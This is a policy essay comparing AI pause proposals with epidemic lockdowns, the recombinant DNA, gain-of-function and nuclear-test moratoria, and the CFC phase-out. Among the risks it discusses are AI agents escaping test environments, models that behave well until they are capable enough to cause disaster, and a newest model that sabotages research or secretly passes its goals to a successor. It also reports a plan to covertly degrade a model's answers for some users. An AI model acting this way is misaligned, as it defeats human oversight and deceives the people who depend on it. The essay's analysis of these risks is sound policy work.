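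There is good evidence that reducing contact slowed the disease, and fairly good evidence that limits on gatherings accounted for much of that effect. The evidence on how many deaths compulsory stay-at-home orders prevented is much weaker. A government that had already closed schools and banned gatherings would have needed a specific reason to add a stay-at-home order, such as hospitals close to collapse or the chance to end restrictions much sooner.

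### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator would have far less data than governments had in 2020, when new case numbers arrived every day. Spiliopoulos assumed that a change in the rules would affect reported cases after about two weeks and deaths after about four, so a government could notice and correct a mistake within a month or two. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so a regulator would have no similar count to track. If a pause reduced the yearly risk from 10% to 9%, nobody could observe the difference, and researchers couldn't compare 41 countries to find out which measure had lowered the risk.

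Some harms from AI can be counted, including cyberattacks, attempts at fraud and agents that escape from test environments. A regulator could use these counts to adjust restrictions, much as the Bahia algorithm adjusts restrictions on contact, provided companies report incidents honestly. A run of minor incidents might give some warning of loss of control, but a period without any would be weak evidence of safety, because a system might behave well until it is capable enough to cause a disaster.

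The lesson about growth does apply to AI compute, but over months rather than days. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week. A developer's compute that doubles every six months takes about 14 months to grow as much. Delaying restrictions by a week therefore matters little, but delaying them by a year lets compute quadruple, and passing a law or negotiating a treaty can easily take that long.

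The case for erring on the early side is less clear for AI than for an epidemic. In both cases, a government that acts too late may be unable to undo the harm. But a government that locks down too early can usually lock down again, while a country that pauses AI too early may use up its lead over rivals that didn't pause. The epidemic models therefore give more support to early steps that impose little burden, such as registering chips and practising mild limits on research, than to an early full pause. They also favour mild, lasting restrictions, which make the timing of stricter measures less critical.

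The rebound in infections after a restriction ends resembles the overhang that a pause in AI can leave behind. In the basic epidemic model, the later wave is never higher than the one that would have come without the restriction, but AI progress has no such limit. Catching a disease also makes people immune, whereas surviving weaker AI systems doesn't protect anyone against stronger ones. Any protection has to come from safety research done during the pause, which makes that research more like a vaccine. The length of the pause should therefore depend on how the research is going, just as the length of a lockdown meant to last until a vaccine is ready should depend on the vaccine's progress.

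The percentages for individual measures, such as the 38% reduction in $R$ from closing schools and universities, can't be used to estimate the effects of AI restrictions like closing a data centre. Spiliopoulos's results also don't show that moderate limits on AI would achieve most of the benefit. Mild rules may have worked against COVID-19 because people had their own reasons to avoid infection, whereas AI companies profit from moving quickly and most of the harm could fall on others.

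Epidemic policy also had a natural target, which was to get $R$ below 1. Infections then shrink, and a government can tell from case numbers whether it has reached the target. AI has no known level of restriction at which the danger starts to shrink by itself. The closest equivalent may be the point at which safety work keeps pace with capability, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but regulators have no test for whether they have reached it.

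## What do pauses and phase-outs in other technologies show?

Restrictions on AI would mainly bind the researchers, companies and governments developing it, whereas epidemic restrictions apply to whole populations. Such groups have stopped work on other technologies. Biologists postponed some of the first genetic-engineering experiments, the US government stopped paying for some research that could make viruses more dangerous, three nuclear powers suspended weapons tests, and almost every country phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

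### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces much of the alarm to an experiment that Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned in 1971. She wanted to put genes from a tumour virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She dropped the plan after the biologist Robert Pollack warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. In 1973 her colleague John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, got bacteria to copy and express animal genes, which made both the dangers and the profits seem much closer.

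In July 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Both involved DNA that copies itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. According to *Trust in Science*, one type would create plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other would join self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Nobody had the power to enforce the request. The halt had no fixed length and was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks.

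That conference met seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most work could then resume with precautions, while a few of the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

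The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility with airlocks, and grades of weakened bacteria. In one grade, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A researcher who wanted to copy random pieces of primate DNA needed either the strictest laboratory or a less strict one with even weaker bacteria. Work on DNA from harmless microbes required far fewer precautions.

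A general stop delays the safest experiments until the argument about the most dangerous ones is settled. Grading the limits by risk meant the safest experiments didn't have to wait. It also let NIH correct its first guesses by moving one class of experiment up or down a level without reopening the whole debate.

Most of the corrections loosened the rules. In experiments published in 1979, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Researchers had also worked with recombinant bacteria for years without any known illness from them. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or allowed at the lowest containment levels.

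The danger may have been small all along, so the good outcome doesn't show that the moratorium prevented a disaster. But in 1974 the scientists didn't know how large the danger was, and to find out they only had to delay a narrow set of experiments for a short time.

Commercial interests grew during the moratorium. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that the patent would help it control how people used the technology, but Yi finds little evidence of this. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. The guidelines applied only to institutions with NIH support, as a condition of their grants, so private companies could ignore them.

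They still lasted for half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, and would still set the level of oversight by risk. The policy would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It is controversial when it could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it.

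In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The researchers ended it when they judged that some countries had put suitable rules in place and others were close to doing so.

The government's own pause began on October 17, 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at leading US laboratories. It stopped federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals through the air. It covered funding from every federal agency but not private funding. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

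The pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. The government's advisers held public meetings, commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits, and delivered their recommendations in May 2016, halfway through. Agreeing on a policy and setting it up took the other 19 months. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause that December, once NIH's parent department had its own review process.

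The US moratorium on funding high-risk virus research covered 21 projects, but the government later funded ten of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Francis Collins, who then led NIH, described the policy that replaced the moratorium as "just a way of regularizing the process".

The review covered any project likely to create a highly contagious and highly dangerous human pathogen, whatever organism the work started from. Officials above the funding agency then asked whether such a pathogen could credibly cause a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the review a small step forward but thought it should reject such experiments altogether. He also wanted the limits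 to cover privately funded work.

Only four proposals went through the review in seven years. Officials approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Four is suspiciously few, because in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 out of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. He concludes that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the dangerous work was not being reviewed.

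The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that institutions had prepared for a broader policy due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an order that discarded it. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a replacement policy, with a deadline of 120 days. The suspension covered seven kinds of result that could seriously harm society, including making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs.

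In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would consider no exceptions. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged 172 others for possible suspension, according to press reports cited by Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended. Most used standard methods to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it.

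NIH's own experts had judged some of these studies safe. NIH replied, in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that its staff should have listed every project that might fall under the order, rather than deciding for themselves which ones did. Listing so broadly is defensible as a temporary precaution because it lets someone else check the doubtful cases, but it becomes harmful if nobody checks them. A letter led by the American Society for Microbiology warned that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests.

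The government missed its September deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and published the replacement on July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order. That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. An independent body is to review borderline projects, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that the rules don't apply to their work. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. Officials must review the policy at least every four years. Banning privately funded experiments would still require a new law.

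Even then, the suspension continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that flagged projects would stay paused until the review body existed and NIH had issued its own rules. In September 2026, 16 months after the order, NIH's website still listed them as paused.

Both government pauses ended, or were due to end, when officials finished a policy and put it in place, which took more than a year both times. The researchers in the paused projects could do nothing to speed this up, whereas a developer facing an AI restriction with a safety milestone could work towards meeting that milestone.

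### Nuclear tests

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people all over the world, and traces were turning up in milk and children's teeth. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year while the nuclear powers negotiated a ban. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, and after that all three countries had stopped.

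This moratorium rested on parallel promises by three governments, with no treaty or inspections. They kept it in place after the first year while the talks continued. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. By early November it had exploded more than 50 devices, including the largest ever tested, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it during the test-ban negotiations.

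The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed almost eight months to start a large series in the atmosphere. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. The moratorium had held for 34 months, and it failed without anyone cheating in secret. The Soviet Union gained an advantage because it was better prepared to resume testing. An AI company that stops training could similarly keep its data, code and chips ready to resume, which would put it ahead of a rival that had let its preparations lapse.

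A complete ban on nuclear tests failed over inspections. Seismometers could detect large underground explosions, but small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

The negotiators solved this by leaving out underground tests. The treaty the three countries signed in August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. Underground tests remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The treaty has no end date, but a member can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

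The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty substantially reduced fallout by moving American, Soviet and British testing underground. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

Whether the treaty succeeded therefore depends on its aim. Banning only visible tests reduced fallout because those tests caused most of it. The same approach would be weaker for AI if governments could detect large training runs but not the research inside a company, because some of the danger would move into that research.

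### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

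Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Its first limits were too weak to stop ozone depletion, and governments tightened them as evidence and substitutes improved.

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989, a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
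| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The protocol made this tightening fairly easy. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. Governments can then agree on faster cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the new schedule binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify before it applies there.

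Countries could get exemptions only for uses that were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no workable alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified for years after 1996. Poorer countries got about ten extra years before their cuts began and had until 2010 to stop producing and using CFCs. From 1991, richer countries paid into a fund that helped cover poorer countries' costs.

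Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from the replacements. DuPont, the largest, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A believable schedule of cuts thus helped bring about the substitutes needed to carry it out.

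The agreement later survived a serious violation. Countries were all supposed to stop producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, by 2010. But from about 2012 its concentration in the air fell more slowly than scientists expected. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Investigators from a campaign group found foam factories in China that were still using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

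Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The rest remained unexplained, partly because monitoring stations don't cover much of the world. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise. Scientists took about five years to detect the violation, but it stopped soon after they published the evidence.

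A five-year delay in detecting a violation was tolerable because ozone loss builds up slowly. Production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by about 99%, and in 2022 an international scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. A restriction on AI could last less than five years, so the same delay could leave a violation undetected for the whole restriction.

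### How the cases compare

| Case | Main actors | Substitutes | Detection | Commercial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small field of researchers | Safer versions of the same experiments | Mostly through colleagues | Small at first, large within a few years |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | US agencies and 21 projects | Safer methods for some questions | Easy in grant records, hard for private work | Small |
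| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | Three states, then France and China | Underground tests | Easy except for underground tests | Small, but military stakes were huge |
| CFCs, from 1987 | A few large producers, eventually every country | Available within years for most uses | Trade and production records, and air samples after a delay | Large, but producers could sell the substitutes |

These four cases can't show how often pauses and phase-outs succeed. People remember them because they went unusually well or badly, and nobody has a full list of the attempts that fizzled out. Four cases would be too few even if they had been chosen at random, because all four would succeed one time in 16 if the true success rate were only 50%. It also isn't clear which cases count as successes. The 1958 moratorium collapsed but may have helped lead to the treaty, and the recombinant DNA pause may have guarded against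 a danger that hardly existed.

These cases are more useful for showing what a restriction depends on. Having few actors made agreement easier, but even with only three states in the nuclear test moratorium, one of them could end it for everyone. Substitutes seem to have mattered at least as much. CFC users could switch to other chemicals and the nuclear powers could test underground, so neither group had to give up what it wanted most.

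Detecting violations worked best when the evidence crossed borders by itself, as fallout and CFCs do. Inspectors might notice a large AI training run, but the resulting model emits nothing that a monitoring station in another country could measure.

For AI, the number of actors looks fairly favourable, since a few companies own most of the chips and even fewer build the leading models. Substitutes are the harder problem, because a developer that wants the most capable system has no safer product that gives it the same advantage, though a hospital or a bank might manage with a smaller or older model. The biologists of 1974 paused before they had an industry to protect, whereas AI companies already have customers and investors. That makes the companies more like DuPont in 1986, except that they have no replacement to sell.

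## Should restrictions cover everything or only certain activities?

The biologists of 1974 postponed two types of experiment and carried on with the rest. Anyone drafting a restriction on AI has to make a similar choice. A blanket rule, such as a ban on new data centres, is simple to write, quick to impose and hard to evade, but it also stops work that endangers nobody. A targeted rule stops less of that work, but to enforce it regulators need good information about who is doing what, and companies have a reason to move their work just outside what the rule covers.

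Whether a blanket or a targeted rule is better depends on how large the danger is and how much of it the targeted rule misses. Suppose a blanket rule does 10 units of harm and removes a danger completely, while a targeted rule does 1 unit of harm but misses part of the danger. If the danger's expected harm (its probability times its size) is 20 units, the targeted rule is better as long as it misses less than 45% of the danger. If the expected harm is 100 units, it must miss less than 9%. People who think AI could cause human extinction put the expected harm far higher than that, so they may prefer a blanket rule even if a targeted one would miss only a small part of the danger.

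### Lockdowns that differ by age

Economists studied the same trade-off during COVID-19. In a 2020 working paper, *A Multi-Risk SIR Model with Optimally Targeted Lockdown*, Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues divided American adults into three age groups: 20 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 and over. They assumed an infection was about 60 times as likely to kill someone in the oldest group as someone in the youngest. They then looked for the best lockdown with the same rules for everyone and the best one with rules that could differ by age.

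Under the best uniform lockdown, 1.83% of adults died, compared with 0.71% under the best targeted lockdown with the same economic cost, 24.3% of a year's GDP. That is a difference of about 2.7 million lives. Nearly all of the gain came from stricter rules for people over 65. A long, strict lockdown for that group protects those most likely to die and lets younger people, who do most of the paid work, return to normal sooner. The economic cost is lost output, so the effect of more than a year of isolation on an older person counts for little in the calculation.

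The main objection is that governments can't keep the groups apart. Many public-health experts raised it in October 2020 against the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to shield vulnerable people and let everyone else live normally. Older people often live with younger relatives, and those in care homes depend on younger staff. Suppose an unprotected older person has an 80% chance of catching the disease during the epidemic. In the standard model, removing 90% of the person's exposure through shielding lowers this chance to 15%, but removing half lowers it only to 55%. Acemoglu and his colleagues also found that targeted lockdowns work best when governments reduce contact between the groups and isolate infected people.

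AI activities are even harder to separate. A government can check someone's age on an identity card, but a developer may use the same chips and the same model to serve customers in the morning and do AI research in the afternoon. Developers also move work between activities much faster than people move between age groups.

### Data centres and large training runs

One of the broadest measures proposed in the United States is a national moratorium on building AI data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025 to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Texas paused grid approvals in 2026 for reasons other than AI safety. Such a pause can still slow AI by leaving new chips without power, whatever their owners want to use them for.

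A moratorium on data centres limits how much compute a company has, but not what the company does with it. Suppose a developer has one million chips, half for research and half for customers, and normally doubles its fleet every six months. If the government freezes the fleet, the developer can keep research growing at its usual pace for six months by moving all its customer chips to research, so customers would lose their service before research slowed. The developer might not go that far, because it would lose revenue, but the example shows how a very broad measure can fail to slow the most dangerous activity. IFP objects that a ban would also prevent people from using new AI capacity to solve other problems.

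A ban on large training runs leaves existing services alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping training compute worldwide while letting people keep using today's AI. Better methods would gradually reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model until it fell below any cap, so supporters of such a ban usually want to restrict some research as well, which makes the measure much broader.

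Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Although the bill would leave all weaker systems legal, regulators would probably have to enforce it through a broader limit on training or research, because developers can't reliably predict before a training run how capable the model will be.

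### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed halting frontier training for about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the science magazine Nautilus. The new chips would restrict operations that training requires but inference doesn't. Manufacturers could also design the chips to run only models that had met safety standards.

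Some chips already have one model's weights built into their circuits. Few companies want them because new models soon replace old ones. A halt to training would make these chips more attractive, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three members of the group. Under its proposal, governments would phase out older chips as inference-only chips became available. Scientists could still train models for declared research in internationally governed "preserves".

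How long the halt could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, training an equally good model in the same time would take about two chips after ten years. If the halt slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, training would take about 1,700 chips. A slowdown like this is plausible because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows how large it would be.

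The plan also leaves some AI research possible. Existing models could still write code and suggest new training methods. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to having a model attempt tasks, which is inference. So a country could do that part on legal chips and adjust the weights on a small hidden stock of older chips. Holliday claims only that models could not improve themselves by training successors on the new chips.

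The group studied only a halt that both the United States and China want, provided each can check on the other. A country acting alone would take a much larger risk by giving up the chips needed for training than by pausing for a few months, because rebuilding the stock would take years.

### Limits on one use or one group of customers

Two events in June 2026 show how hard it can be to keep a narrow restriction from affecting other activities. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and planned to make its answers subtly worse, without telling users, when they seemed to be developing a frontier language model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. Critics feared that the restriction would also affect academics who test models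 or do AI research in the public interest. They added that nobody could trust a model that might secretly be giving worse answers, and Anthropic soon gave in to the criticism.

A few days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the department cited national security but didn't define the concern. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the order apparently came after Amazon's chief executive called the government about ways around Fable's safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Fable went offline for everyone that day.

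The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic presumably couldn't check every user's nationality within hours, so Americans lost access to a model they were still allowed to use. A targeted rule can have the same effect as a blanket one if a company can't tell who or what the rule covers.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

The most closely watched targeted proposals concern AI models that help build their successors. If each model makes research faster, the next one arrives sooner and speeds up research again. A waiting period would slow this loop by making companies use older models for research, though they could still train and sell new ones.

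The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag is one such rule. Amodei wants Congress to require a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop from running out of control and give people time to study each model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier but exempts safety work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

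A simple calculation shows when a wait matters. Suppose a company would need six months to build its next model with the help of older models, and the newest model would make that work $k$ times as fast. If the company has to wait $L$ months before using the newest model, the work takes

$$\frac{6}{k}+L\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

months, as long as the wait is no longer than six months. With a longer wait, the work takes the full six months.

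| How much faster the newest model makes research | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 5.5 months | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.6 months | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6 |

In this example, a 14-day wait cancels about 8% of the time the newest model would save, whatever its speed. A wait of 60 to 90 days cancels between a third and a half, and nine months cancels all of it. If the newest model barely helps, there is little time to lose, so even the nine-month wait costs only about two weeks. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait adds more than five months. (The last column assumes that the older models have already completed their own waits. If they haven't, progress would be slower still.)

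This is why the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development might accept the rule. Compared with compute floors, the lag would allow faster progress while models are weak and slow it more once they are strong.

A wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. With a 14-day wait, models could help build their successors up to 26 times a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six rounds a year, and a nine-month wait would allow four rounds in three years. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. The 14-day trial is therefore useful mainly as practice and as a short period for tests, while the longer waits could prevent a sudden acceleration.

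Besides slowing progress, a lag delays when a model could sabotage research or secretly pass its own goals on to its successor. The newest model is likely to be the best at hiding this. Researchers can look for signs of it during the wait, but a fixed wait doesn't ensure that they will find them.

None of these waiting periods limits the size of a training run or stops people from using older models to improve their methods. A company could prepare its experiments during the wait and start them all on the day it ends. Regulators would also have to decide when a model counts as new. If every small update started a new waiting period, a company might delay a security fix, but if no update did, the company could turn an old model into a much stronger one without waiting.

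### Why safety work is hard to exempt

Safety researchers need access to the newest models, so a wait without exemptions could delay the safety work it is supposed to help. But the AI Futures Project expects most AI research to contribute to both safety and capability, and companies know far more about their own projects than a regulator does. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

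It can also be hard to tell whether everyday tasks count as safety work. For example, a company might ask its newest model to find out why an older one gives false answers. The findings may make the next model more honest, but also more accurate and more useful for AI research. A researcher could call this safety work in good faith, but a company could also use that label to get around the wait.

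The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to evade. It also suggests letting companies do safety research only with compute reserved for published work. A regulator could also allow researchers to study the newest model but require them to use older models as assistants. This distinction is easier to define, but safety researchers would lose their best assistant during the wait.

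The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice, though they would need to see what models are doing. An international rule would require much wider monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automated classifiers to examine users' prompts and the models' answers and tool use. Inference needs relatively few chips, so governments would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was breaking the rule. A ban on one activity could therefore require more surveillance than a ban on large training runs, even though it would stop much less work.

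### The effect on a country's lead

Restricting research and delaying releases also affect rivals differently. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites IFP's estimate that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half.

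If American companies released each new model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the American lead, or even widen it. Limits on American compute or research methods would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates depend heavily on how much distillation helps Chinese companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they have made distillation much harder.

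Under a nine-month research lag, the public would probably get each new model before its maker used it for research. Chinese developers could then reach the model through resellers and use it to speed up their own research while its maker was still waiting. A long lag would therefore also need controls on some customers, and the Fable episode shows how easily such controls can affect too many people.

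### Narrow measures or a general halt

In August 2026, IFP (the Institute for Progress) proposed five criteria for what governments should do in the near term about automated AI research. It wants measures that

1. target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
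4. don't systematically put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
5. don't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP's own proposals are mostly preparation. They include better reporting by companies, technology for checking compliance, and at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

A legal waiting period does fairly well by these criteria. It doesn't restrict customers' access, and it does little harm if new models turn out not to speed up research much. A voluntary wait does worse on the fourth criterion because it slows only the companies that adopt it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was slowing down. A ban on data centres fails the second criterion, since people couldn't get more compute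 even for harmless uses of existing AI.

Supporters of a general halt would object most to the third criterion. A halt is extremely expensive if advanced AI turns out to be safe, so IFP's test excludes it even if there is a substantial chance of disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a halt the only acceptable protection against AI that could permanently take power from people and possibly cause extinction, and says it would also reduce many other risks. Casar similarly argues that slowing down is not enough and that governments must ban AI too powerful for people to control.

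The case for a broad halt is strongest if regulators can't identify the dangerous activities in advance. A targeted rule might cover AI research by large companies but miss a new method discovered elsewhere. If that method led to extinction, nobody could correct the rule afterwards. But a halt could also miss a dangerous method unless it covers every route to a dangerous model, and a broader halt is harder to get countries to accept.

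Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first. As thezvi points out, this is mainly an objection to a halt that excludes China. Amodei also wants the benefits of AI and believes companies can build it safely, but he hasn't made clear whether he would support a halt that included everyone. An enforceable agreement with China could remove his objection about authoritarian countries, but only evidence about the risks and benefits of AI could settle the others.

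Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that governments should distinguish between AI capabilities, treating those that could let AI act powerfully in the world as a major risk and speeding up more helpful ones. This could reduce what people lose under a restriction, because they would get some of the benefits sooner. The approach works only to the extent that developers can build the helpful systems without making the dangerous ones easier to build. Separating safety research from capability research poses the same difficulty.

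### Small developers and the charge of protecting incumbents

Many proposals apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic (2026) suggests covering companies that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A university or small start-up would be exempt, and regulators would have only a few companies to inspect.

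The exemption also leaves a gap near the frontier. A company with $300 million in revenue and $800 million in research spending would be exempt however large its models were. More efficient training will let smaller companies build models that once needed enormous budgets. Anthropic accepts that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capability, but a small developer might then have to pay for extensive tests to prove that it is exempt.

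Some critics say rules for frontier companies protect those companies from competition. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only incumbents can afford large legal teams, so they will write the rules and shut others out. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

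The criticism has some merit because fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. The exemption protects start-ups while they are small, but they lose it just as they begin to compete with the leaders.

This criticism applies less to a research lag. Under Anthropic's version, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, so a challenger that is still catching up can use its newest model immediately. A long halt to training would protect incumbents far more, because nobody could train a better model to compete with theirs. The Mint article acknowledges this danger and says governments would have to stop the existing developers from exploiting their market power.

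Le Pogam also objects that Amodei, who writes at length about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold power over it. A fixed wait for every frontier company gives officials little room to favour one over another. But Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait, so Congress would need to limit extensions and specify what evidence could justify them.

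## How do compliance and enforcement change the choice?

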